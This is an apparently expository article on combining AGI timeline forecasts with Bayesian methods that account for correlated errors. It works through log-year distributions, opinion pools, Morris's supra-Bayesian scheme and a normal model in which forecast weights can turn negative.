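# Supra-Bayesian combination of AGI timeline forecasts with correlated errors

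## The problem of combining AGI forecasts that share their errors

Supra-Bayesian combination is a statistical method for merging several forecasts of one unknown quantity into a single probability distribution. The decision maker, the person who needs the answer, starts with a prior opinion and treats other people's forecasts as data. They then update that opinion using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Here, the unknown quantity is the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

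Anyone who has to plan around the arrival of AGI, such as a foundation deciding how fast to spend its money, will find many forecasts but little agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert on a standing panel gave 2050. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030 in late 2026, down from the 2033 that 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recorded in February. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

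Some of this gap comes from different tests for AGI rather than disagreement. The expert panel's test requires an AI system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A majority of the panel must agree that such a system exists. Metaculus uses a different test with four conditions. But definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of two decades, and the planner still needs one distribution.

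### Arrival distributions and log years

An arrival distribution is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, possibly with some probability on "never". Its median is the year by which the source gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and its lower and upper quartiles are the years by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. The distance between the quartiles is one measure of the spread, or how unsure the source is. The mean is less useful because any probability on "never" leaves it undefined, as the LessWrong note *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains.

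The expert panel's median was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If a single forecaster held all of these views, the other 20% would push that forecaster's overall median back to about 2057, seven years later.

AGI forecasters tend to be wrong by a factor more than by a fixed number of years. A three-year error matters much more when AGI is four years away than when it is forty years away. It therefore makes sense to work in log years, the natural logarithm of the number of years from a fixed reference date to arrival. Equal distances in log years are equal ratios of waiting time, so the step from 5 years to 10 is as long as the step from 20 to 40, about 0.69. Log years also rule out arrival before the reference date, which a bell curve over calendar years would allow.

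Taking logarithms also changes the shape of a distribution. The panel's lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026, so the late side is longer than the early side, 15 years against 11. The logarithms of those figures are 2.565, 3.178 and 3.664, which makes the early side longer, 0.61 against 0.49. Some of that reversal comes from the cut-off at 2100, because the missing 20% all belongs on the late side. A distribution that is normal (bell-shaped) in log years is log-normal in years. A commenter on *What's a good probability distribution family*, another LessWrong discussion, thought the log-normal was a good first guess for AGI but that its tails were too small at both ends.

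Expressing forecasts in log years requires every source to use the same reference date, because moving the date changes the logarithms, most of all for the earliest forecasts. The decision maker also has to separately track the probability that AGI never arrives, because "never" has no logarithm.

### Errors, and errors in common

A forecast error is a source's central estimate minus the true value, measured here in log years. A positive error means the source expected the event too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would take about 29 years, until about 2054, to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, after about 1.75 years, though the result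 had not been formally validated when he wrote in October. If the solution stands, the error is ln 29 − ln 1.75, or roughly 2.8 log years, so the forecast wait was more than sixteen times the actual wait.

We can learn little about a source from one error. Suppose two sources, A and B, have both forecast the dates of four earlier milestones, and we now know when all four occurred. The numbers below are invented.

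| Milestone | Error of A | Error of B | A minus its average | B minus its average | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The bias is the average error, which is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, A's forecast waits are about 35% too long. The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from the bias. It is 0.05 for each source, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.22. The covariance is the average of the products in the last column, 0.04. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two sources' errors have no linear relationship.

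A decision maker can remove a forecaster's known bias by subtracting it, but she can't remove the correlation between forecasters' errors this way. If the errors of forecasters A and B have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, B's forecasts tend to be unusually late on the same questions as A's, so someone who has already heard A's forecast learns rather little from B's.

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody has a table like this one for it. The decision maker has to estimate the variances and the correlation by judging how the sources could go wrong, which makes bias and correlation hard to separate. Todd found that superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), AI experts and the general public all expected slower AI progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. One such episode cannot show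 whether these groups regularly underestimate progress or were all surprised once. The distinction hardly matters for the next forecast, because the groups may share a mistake again, and a decision maker who does not know its size or direction in advance should assign their errors a positive correlation.

The most obvious reason forecasts share errors is that they rely on the same evidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their forecasts sharply earlier. The biggest single reason was a report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. The Metaculus page for its AGI question lists the AI Futures post as a key factor pointing to earlier arrival. It is unclear how much the post influenced Metaculus forecasters. But if METR's estimate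 is too high, the AI Futures forecast is probably too early, and the Metaculus forecast may be too early for the same reason. A planner who treated the two forecasts as independent could therefore count METR's estimate twice.

Suppose the planner starts at even odds on AGI by some given year, and two forecasters who started from the same even odds each report 70%. If they reached 70% from separate evidence, the planner should multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both forecasters read the same report and nothing else, the second forecast adds no new information, and the planner should end at 70%. The planner can tell these cases apart only by knowing where the forecasts came from, and most real pairs of forecasts fall somewhere between the two.

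Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, treats this dependence as the main difficulty in combining expert judgments. His analyses show that m dependent experts are equivalent to k independent ones, where k is at most m, and sometimes the exact k can be found. The data needed to find k are hard to get for AGI forecasters. One commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning under wide uncertainty, keeps his published probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid contributing to a cascade of deference. But he says he cannot fully separate his independent views from his deference to others, because his views come from talking to many people.

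### Two pools and what they leave out

The usual way to merge distributions is to average them. Write p₁(t), …, pₙ(t) for the sources' probability densities over the arrival time t, and w₁, …, wₙ for weights that add up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the densities:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i(t)$$

The logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the total probability is one:

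$$p_{\text{log}}(t) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(t)^{w_i}}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(s)^{w_i} \, ds}$$

In the linear pool, a date remains plausible if at least one source with positive weight finds it plausible. The logarithmic pool favors dates that all the sources find plausible, and if any source with positive weight gives a date zero density, the pool does too. For example, suppose two equally weighted sources have medians 5 and 20 years away, and each is normal in log years with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both pools then have a median of 10 years, but the quartiles are about 4.9 and 20.3 years for the linear pool and 6.7 and 15.0 years for the logarithmic pool, so the planner's uncertainty depends on the choice of formula even when the evidence about AI is the same.

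Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used both kinds of average in a January 2023 review of AGI forecasts. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by trustworthiness. A linear average of five explicit models had a median of 2089. For five judgment-based forecasts, the group took a geometric average of the odds that AGI would have arrived by each year, which is equivalent to logarithmic pooling of a separate yes-or-no question for each year. The resulting median was 2045. The two medians summarize different forecasts, so the averaging method does not explain the whole 44-year gap, but Epoch AI warned that its combined dates depended on the weights and even more on the aggregation method.

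The weights reflected how much the staff trusted each forecast but did not account for the considerable overlap among the forecasts. The largest weight among the judgment-based forecasts, 0.40, went to Samotsvety, a team whose members had performed well on Metaculus and in other contests, and the next largest, 0.23, went to Metaculus itself. A personal forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra relied on the same model that headed the list of explicit models. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the review was titled *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a commenter wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were and assumed that the Metaculus figure already incorporated the others.

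Neither formula takes that information as an input. If two forecasts are identical, either pool returns the same distribution, whether the second source worked alone or copied the first. The planner in the earlier example would get 70% in both cases. She could reduce the weight of a suspected copy by hand, but the formulas don't specify by how much, and if she has only two identical forecasts, no weights that sum to one will change the result. Some versions of the logarithmic pool let the weights sum to more than one, so agreement does narrow the distribution, but the total weight is then an implicit guess about how independent the sources are.

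Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved a related result about the linear pool, which is a weighted average of forecasts. A source is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely. A planner who averages calibrated AGI forecasts should therefore expect the combined forecast to be too uncertain.

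One advantage of pooling, as Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) note in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, is that it needs only the densities themselves, with no assumptions about how each source reached its view. A fuller Bayesian answer generally also needs the sources' priors, the likelihoods they used and the dependence between them. When nobody can say anything useful about shared errors, a simple average at least avoids false precision. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single way of combining forecasts is best in all circumstances. With AGI forecasts, however, a planner usually knows something about who reads whom, and a pool does not use that knowledge.

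### The supra-Bayesian alternative

A supra-Bayesian decision maker treats the forecasts as random observations, states how probable that set of forecasts would be for each possible arrival date, and updates a prior by Bayes' theorem. Koliander and colleagues write this probability as p(q₁, …, q_K | θ), the joint probability of all K forecasts given the true value θ. Unlike pooling, the method therefore requires specifying how the forecasts vary together. It is demanding to set up because, as *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) explains, somebody must choose the supra-Bayesian, or supply a prior for a fictitious one, and then specify a joint distribution over everyone else's beliefs.

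The decision maker starts with that likelihood, which Morris's scheme puts in its general form, and then has to describe the dependence between the sources' errors. In the simplest model she fills in an error covariance matrix, Σ, which lists each source's error variance and the covariance of each pair. She can infer its entries from the evidence that the sources share, or use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution, when the forecasts are too skewed for a bell curve. Next she has to put the published AGI forecasts, which use different tests and conditions, on one scale of log years before she can calculate a combined median and spread. No AGI forecast has yet resolved, so she cannot check Σ against AGI outcomes. She has to calculate how far the answer moves when Σ is wrong, and look to fields with known outcomes for evidence that the models work.

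## Forecasts as data: Morris's Bayesian scheme

In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Winkler compared several ways to merge experts' distributions, some using formulas and others using rounds of feedback or group discussion. The merged distribution then served as an input to a Bayesian analysis. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Morris introduced the supra-Bayesian approach by applying Bayes' theorem to the merging itself.

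Write θ for the arrival time of AGI in log years, p(θ) for the decision maker's prior and g₁, …, gₙ for the densities that the sources state. Then

$$p(\theta \mid g_1,\dots,g_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, L(g_1,\dots,g_n \mid \theta)$$

L is the likelihood, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the decision maker rescales the right-hand side to make the total probability one. "Never" can be another possible value of θ, with its own prior probability and likelihood.

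Unlike an average, the formula's result can lie outside the range of the forecasts. The decision maker also has a view of what each source might say before she hears any forecast, so she can work out in advance what consulting a source is worth to her. Morris took up this problem in the same paper.

### What the likelihood has to contain

Suppose a decision maker gives "AGI by 2035" a prior probability of 0.3, and a forecaster tells her 0.7. To update, she needs the probability that he would say 0.7 if AGI will arrive by 2035, and the probability that he would say it if AGI will not. If she chooses 0.35 and 0.15, their ratio of 7/3 moves her odds from 3/7 to 1, a probability of 0.50. For an enthusiast who would say 0.7 in most circumstances, she might choose 0.60 and 0.50 instead. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the same forecast raises her probability to 0.34.

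When the sources state whole distributions, the likelihood must account for each source's bias and its precision, meaning how tightly its central estimates cluster after the decision maker removes the bias. Precision can differ a lot from the spread a source states. A forecaster may give quartiles two years apart even though his central estimates usually miss by ten years.

A second source brings in dependence. The joint likelihood splits into two factors:

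$$L(g_1,g_2 \mid \theta) = L(g_1 \mid \theta)\, L(g_2 \mid g_1,\theta)$$

The last factor is the probability of the second forecast given θ and the first forecast. If the second forecaster copies the first, this factor is 1 for every θ, so the second forecast doesn't change the posterior for θ.

Even a 50% chance of copying can remove most of the effect of a second forecast. Suppose the decision maker thinks the second forecaster is equally likely to have copied the first or worked alone. Working alone, he would forecast 0.7 with the same probabilities as the first forecaster, 0.35 if AGI is coming by 2035 and 0.15 if it is not. After one forecast of 0.7, the probability of hearing another is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675 if AGI is coming by 2035, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 if it is not. The ratio is about 1.17, so the second forecast moves the decision maker only from 0.50 to 0.54,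 whereas a forecast known to be independent would have moved her to 0.70. The second forecast has so little effect because a copier always agrees, so agreement makes copying more likely.

The number of such judgments grows rapidly with the number of forecasters. If five forecasters each choose one of eleven probabilities (0, 0.1, ..., 1), there are 161,051 possible sets of forecasts, and the decision maker needs a probability for each set under each outcome. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) calls Morris's approach theoretically elegant but difficult to apply because the likelihood is so complicated. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) doubts that anyone could say where such a rich model would come from or how a group could agree on it, but adds that a strict Bayesian might have to use one. In practice, people assume a shape for L. For example, a normal likelihood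 for five sources needs five biases, five variances and ten covariances.

### Multiplying by a calibrated source's density

In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris identified a case in which the decision maker can read the likelihood off the forecast. He proved that, for one expert and a continuous quantity, she should multiply a calibrated expert's density by her own prior and rescale:

$$p(\theta \mid g) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, g(\theta)$$

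Such a rule can arise as follows. Suppose a forecaster's central estimate of the arrival time θ is m, and he describes his own error, m − θ, by a density h. His stated density for the arrival time is then g(θ) = h(m − θ). If the decision maker agrees that h describes his errors whatever the true date, her probability density for hearing m when the truth is θ is also h(m − θ). Her likelihood is therefore the same function of θ as his stated density, so she can use his density as the likelihood.

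This argument can fail if the forecaster would say "about ten years" almost regardless of the true date, because his errors then depend heavily on that date. It can also fail if whatever misled him also shaped the decision maker's prior.

There is no record of AGI arrivals to check h against, so the decision maker has to judge the calibration herself. Morris's 1977 paper includes a method for this, which he called subjective calibration. For example, she could ask at which percentile of the source's distribution the truth will probably fall. For a calibrated source, every percentile is equally likely. But experts' distributions tend to be too narrow, and *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a Bayesian model to correct them. If she expects the truth to fall between a source's quartiles only 30% of the time, instead of 50%, she could multiply the density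 between the quartiles by 0.6 and the density outside them by 1.4. She would then combine this wider distribution with her prior.

For several experts, Morris derived a simple multiplicative rule. He also proved that a composite density exists that carries the joint information in all their forecasts, and that the decision maker should treat it as the statement of one calibrated expert. If the sources err independently, the composite is proportional to the product of their densities:

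$$p(\theta \mid g_1,\dots,g_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\theta)$$

If they do not, a composite still exists, but it is generally not the plain product. For example, the composite of two copies of a single forecast is that forecast, whereas their product would be too narrow. Finding the composite then requires assessing L.

Unlike averaging, multiplication lets agreement count as evidence. Dietrich and List proved that only multiplicative rules give the same result whether one member learns something before the opinions are combined or the whole group learns it afterwards. This property is attractive when each member's information is private, but it is no longer compelling when the information is correlated, because the combined strength of two correlated pieces of evidence is not the product of their separate strengths.

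### Two forecasters who each say 0.7

Suppose the decision maker still assigns a probability of 0.3 to AGI by 2035, and two calibrated forecasters each tell her 0.7. For a yes-or-no event, the multiplicative rule multiplies odds, which gives 3/7 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 7/3, or a probability of 0.70. This is correct if all three have independent evidence. If the second forecaster only repeats the first, the product should include just one factor of 7/3, which gives a probability of 0.50.

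Both figures assume that the forecasters started from even odds, so that the whole of each 7/3 is evidence. A forecaster who started at 0.3 and moved to 0.7 must have seen something stronger, because his odds rose from 3/7 to 7/3, a factor of 49/9 or about 5.4. To recover a forecaster's evidence, the decision maker has to divide his odds by the odds he started from. Dietrich and List give the equivalent rule for whole distributions, in which pᵢ is the prior of source i:

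$$p(\theta \mid g_1,\dots,g_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i(\theta)}{p_i(\theta)}$$

If all n sources and the decision maker share one prior, this amounts to multiplying the n forecasts together and dividing by the prior n − 1 times. In the example, the starting point matters about as much as the independence of the evidence:

| Where both forecasters started | Independent evidence | Second repeats the first |
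|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, like the decision maker | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The 0.70 at the bottom right of the table is the forecasters' own probability. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) explains why. It defines an expert as someone who shares the decision maker's view of the world but knows more. A decision maker who hears from one such expert should adopt her probability, since it already takes the decision maker's prior into account. If the decision maker knows something the expert does not, the paper advises treating the decision maker as another expert and going back to the opinion they all held before their information diverged. The top row of the table fits that description, with even odds as the common opinion and the decision maker's 0.3 as a third forecast.

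Knowing that a forecaster is calibrated is not enough to determine which row applies. A calibrated forecaster who says 70% may provide a factor of 7/3 to one listener and 5.4 to another, and he gives no new information to someone who has already read everything he has. French's *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) similarly suggested that calibration has no useful definition independent of the decision maker. This is a problem for AGI forecasts because a forecaster who cannot separate his own views from his deference to others, like the commenter on *Broad Timelines*, could hardly say what probability he started from.

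### The dispute over Morris's axioms

Morris (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, tried to avoid assessing the likelihood by deriving a multiplicative rule for events from axioms for combining probabilities. Bordley had derived a multiplicative formula from axioms a year earlier, in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (1982). Morris's paper drew four responses in a 1986 issue of *Management Science*, including one by French. Winkler introduced the responses in *Expert Resolution*.

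Schervish raised the most basic objection in *Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments*, where he showed that no rule can satisfy all of Morris's axioms.

In *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, Lindley argued that one axiom in particular leads to a conflict between the discrete and the continuous cases. An invented example shows how multiplication can produce a conflict of this kind. A source gives a probability of one third to AGI arriving in each of three periods: before 2030, from 2030 to 2035, and after 2035. If the decision maker multiplies period by period, her probability of AGI by 2035 stays at 0.3. But the same forecast implies a probability of two thirds for AGI by 2035, or odds of 2. If she multiplies the odds of that single event, her probability rises to 0.46. The results differ only because she divided up the future differently.

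Lindley wrote that the conflict disappears in a coherent approach, which derives every probability from a single joint distribution. The decision maker would specify how probable the source's whole forecast is given each possible arrival date, update her distribution over dates, and then add up the probability of the dates before 2036. She would get the same answer however she divided the years.

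Clemen's objection matters most for AGI forecasts. He pointed out in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) that the multiplicative rule does not let the decision maker express dependence between her own assessment and the expert's. Suppose her 0.3 comes from a pessimistic report on chip supply, and a forecaster has read the same report and still says 0.7. Multiplying the odds takes her to 0.50, which counts the report twice, in her prior and in his forecast. If she knows nothing that he does not, she should move to 0.70. Clemen added that a decision maker who calibrates the expert properly has to do the task that Morris proposed to avoid.

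Morris published a rejoinder, *Observations on Expert Aggregation*, in the same issue. Lindley and Clemen objected to the axioms, and their objections do not undermine the 1974 scheme. If anything, they support it, since both lead back to the likelihood. The multiplicative rule remains useful as the special case in which the sources' errors are independent of each other and of the decision maker's prior. People who read the same papers and follow the same forecasts are unlikely to have such independent errors.

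### Specifying only part of the likelihood

Between a full likelihood and an axiom there is a middle course. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, studied what a decision maker can conclude about an event when she has specified only some features of the forecasts' distribution. Suppose she states only the forecasts' means, the average value she expects from each source before she hears it, and requires her updating formula to meet a consistency condition. Bayes' theorem then leads to a linear pool that includes her own prior p alongside the forecasts q₁, …, qₙ:

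$$\lambda_0\, p + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, q_i$$

A decision maker's posterior must equal her prior on average, because she cannot expect the forecasts to move her in a known direction. If she expects each forecast to average p, her prior, the weights must add up to one. In the example, where her prior is 0.3 and both forecasts are 0.7, a weight of 0.4 on the prior and 0.3 on each forecast gives a posterior of 0.54. Positive weights that add up to one can never take her above 0.70, however independent the forecasters' evidence is.

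Genest and Schervish also derived a product formula, similar to Bordley's, for conditionally independent experts. This means that once the decision maker knows whether the event occurs, she learns nothing more about one expert's forecast from another's.

Their linear result gives averaging a Bayesian justification but does not supply the weights. Dawid and colleagues also found that if the decision maker would adopt each forecaster's probability on hearing it alone, she cannot coherently use a linear pool in which every weight is positive. With two forecasters, A and B, and no weight on the prior, her expected value for the average after hearing A must equal A's probability, so her expected value for B's probability must equal it too. By the same reasoning, after hearing B, her expected value for A's probability must equal B's. Both conditions can hold only if the two forecasters always agree,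 which would make averaging unnecessary.

Another of their results is that, for any joint distribution of two experts' probabilities, if there is a coherent way to combine them, there is also one that always returns 0 or 1. So even a complete description of how two forecasts move together doesn't determine how to combine them. The decision maker must also specify how the forecasts relate to the event. Observing two AGI forecasts for years would show how the forecasts correlate, but not how their errors do.

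### A prior that already contains the forecasts

In the formula, p(θ) is the decision maker's belief before she hears the forecasts. But anyone who wants to combine AGI forecasts has almost certainly read many of them already. Suppose she held 0.3, read the two forecasts of 0.7, and informally moved to 0.6. If she now enters 0.6 as her prior and updates on the same two forecasts, she counts them twice and gets 0.89. She would have got 0.70 if she had started from 0.3 and the forecasts were independent evidence.

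She could try to recall what she believed before, but few people can reconstruct a view of AGI that excludes everyone else's opinions. Alternatively, she could use a flat prior, which gives equal density to every arrival time in some range. This prior contains no forecasts, but it depends on the scale on which it is flat. Over the range from 1 to 100 years after 2026, the probability of AGI by 2035 is 8% if the prior is flat in years and 48% if it is flat in log years. Two independent forecasts that each multiply the odds by 7/3 raise these probabilities to 32% and 83%. The results also depend on where the range ends, especially for the prior that is flat in years, and a flat prior doesn't naturally include the possibility that AGI never arrives.

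An outside-view prior comes from the record of similar cases and ignores the particulars of this one. A simple version uses Laplace's rule of succession. If the yearly chance of success is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, then after T years of failure the probability of success within the next n years is n/(T + n + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, there have been 70 years without AGI, and the chance of arrival in the nine years to 2035 is 9/80, or about 11%. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, it is 9/24, or about 38%. Updating on the same two forecasts raises these priors to 0.41 and 0.77. To use the outside view, the decision maker must at least state her reference class, which others can dispute. But the prior leaves out most of what is known about AI, on the assumption that the forecasts will supply it.

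The forecasters may have started from the same outside view, in which case the combiner has to remove that shared prior from their forecasts. If both started from 11% and reached 70% on independent evidence, the combined probability is 0.98. If they reached it on the same evidence, it is 0.70. A low shared prior makes each forecaster's evidence look very strong, so wrongly assuming independence causes a larger error. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, by DeGroot and Mortera (1991), begins with such a group, whose members share a prior but see different data. The pool they call optimal also depends on whether the data are conditionally independent.

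Dawid and colleagues advise the decision maker to count herself as one more expert, which seems the best approach for someone who has already read the forecasts. She starts with a wide prior that doesn't draw on anyone's evidence, and preferably tries several to see how much the choice matters. She then enters her current opinion alongside the other sources. Her opinion still overlaps with theirs, but she can now model the overlap. To do so, she has to estimate how strongly her errors correlate with those of the other sources, and if she has spent years reading AGI forecasts, that correlation is probably high.

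## The normal model for correlated errors

To model that overlap, the decision maker needs a likelihood that explicitly includes the correlations between errors. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) develops a model for dependent sources that is easy to solve when the errors are normal.

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the sources' central estimates in log years. Each estimate is the true value plus an error:

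$$x_i = \theta + e_i$$

In the model, the errors have a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Mean zero implies that the decision maker has already subtracted any bias she knows about. The model also assumes that the errors do not depend on θ, so a source is as likely to be wrong by a factor of two when AGI is five years away as when it is forty years away.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, justify using a normal distribution because forecasts go wrong for many reasons, and the sum of many small errors tends toward a normal distribution. They add that it is a natural way to describe the positive dependence that comes from shared information. The first argument is weaker for AGI, where one mistaken assumption, such as one about how far current methods will scale, could account for most of a forecaster's error.

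The formula uses only the central estimate from each source. A source's stated quartiles, however narrow, affect the result only if the decision maker uses them to choose that source's error variance in Σ.

### Solving for the posterior

Collect the estimates in a column x and write **1** for a column of n ones. A prime turns a column into a row. The likelihood is then

$$L(x \mid \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\theta\mathbf{1})'\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\theta\mathbf{1})\right]$$

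The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ does the job that 1/σ² does in the bell curve for a single error. Multiplying out the expression in the exponent gives

$$\theta^2\,\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1} \;-\; 2\theta\,\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}x \;+\; x'\Sigma^{-1}x$$

This is a quadratic in θ, and completing the square turns it into (θ − m)²/v + Q, where

$$m = \frac{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}x}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad Q = (x-m\mathbf{1})'\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-m\mathbf{1})$$

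Q measures how far the estimates lie from m. It does not contain θ, so it cancels when the decision maker normalizes the posterior. If her prior is flat in log years, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

The mean m is a weighted average of the estimates, with weights that add up to one. The posterior median wait is e^m, a weighted geometric average of the forecast waits.

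Suppose the decision maker instead has a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance τ². Precisions, the reciprocals of variances, then add up:

$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{post}}} = \frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{v}, \qquad m_{\text{post}} = v_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\tau^2} + \frac{m}{v}\right)$$

In this model, the prior works like one more source whose error is independent of all the others. If the decision maker has already read the sources, that assumption is false, so she should start from a flat prior and give her own opinion a row and column in Σ.

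Bates and Granger found the same weights in 1969 without using Bayes' theorem. They looked for the weights that minimize the error variance of a weighted average of unbiased forecasts. For weights w that sum to one, that variance is w′Σw, and it is smallest at the weights in m. Dickinson (1975), in *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts*, proved that this minimum is never greater than the error variance of any single forecast in the combination. His guarantee requires the decision maker to know Σ.

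According to Clemen's 1989 review, Halperin had already published the minimum-error combination in 1961 and Geisser its Bayesian counterpart in 1965, but the forecasters of the early 1970s apparently did not notice. In 1818 Laplace worked out how to combine two estimates from their joint distribution, but he concluded the method was not feasible because he did not know how the errors were distributed.

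### How a weight turns negative

For two sources A and B, the formula for m reduces to

$$w_A = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}, \qquad w_B = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

and the posterior variance is

$$v = \frac{\sigma_A^2\,\sigma_B^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

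The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless the two errors are always equal. If A is more accurate than B, B's weight is negative when ρ exceeds σ_A/σ_B.

Suppose source A has a median of 24 years and an error standard deviation of 0.6 log years. Source B has a median of 7 years and an error standard deviation of 1.0. The threshold is then 0.6. If ρ is 0.8, the denominator is 0.36 + 1 − 0.96 = 0.40, A's weight is 0.52/0.40 = 1.3, and B's weight is −0.12/0.40 = −0.3. The combined estimate is 1.3 × ln 24 − 0.3 × ln 7 = 3.55, or about 35 years, which is later than both forecasts. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

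| Error correlation ρ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined median (years) | Posterior standard deviation (log years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 17 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 22 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | −0.30 | 35 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 53 | 0.49 |

Winkler describes the combined distribution as "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence", and in this example the median triples as ρ goes from 0 to 0.9.

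A median outside the range of the forecasts follows from the assumptions. If AGI arrived in 15 years, A would have been too late and B too early, which is unlikely for two sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their errors have the same sign only if AGI arrives in less than 7 years or more than 24. If it arrived in 5 years, A, the more accurate source, would have missed by far more than B. If it arrived in 35 years, both would have been too early and B would have missed by more, as the decision maker expects.

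The size of the correction depends on how B's errors relate to A's. Given A's error, B's average error is ρσ_B/σ_A times as large, or 1.33 times in the example. When A is 0.3 log years too early, B is 0.4 too early on average. B therefore tends to err in the same direction as A but by more, so a B much earlier than A is a sign that A is too early as well. In the example, B is 1.23 log years earlier than A. The model estimates A's error as 0.3 times that gap, so the combined estimate is 0.37 log years later than A, a factor of 1.45. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) interprets negative weights in the same way, as a correction for forecasts that are all too high or all too low.

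They also point out that the right weight on B can be exactly zero. If B's estimate is A's estimate plus unrelated noise, B adds nothing, and the decision maker should keep A's. This happens when ρ equals the threshold, 0.6 in the example. The weight is negative only if B overreacts to whatever misleads A, which could be true of some AGI sources. After an impressive model release, an insider might halve his forecast of the time to AGI while a survey panel cuts its forecast by a tenth. If the release turns out to matter little, both will have moved in the wrong direction, and the insider will have moved further.

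Readers may still reasonably be alarmed by this result, because nobody forecast 35 years and the only reason to believe it is a correlation that the decision maker chose. The problem gets worse as ρ approaches 1. When ρ equals 1, B's error is always exactly 1.67 times A's, so the two forecasts determine the true value. The weights become 2.5 and −1.5, and the model predicts AGI in 152 years with no uncertainty. An informative prior reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A prior with a median of 20 years and a standard deviation of 1.0 log years lowers the combined median at ρ = 0.8 only from 35 to 30 years.

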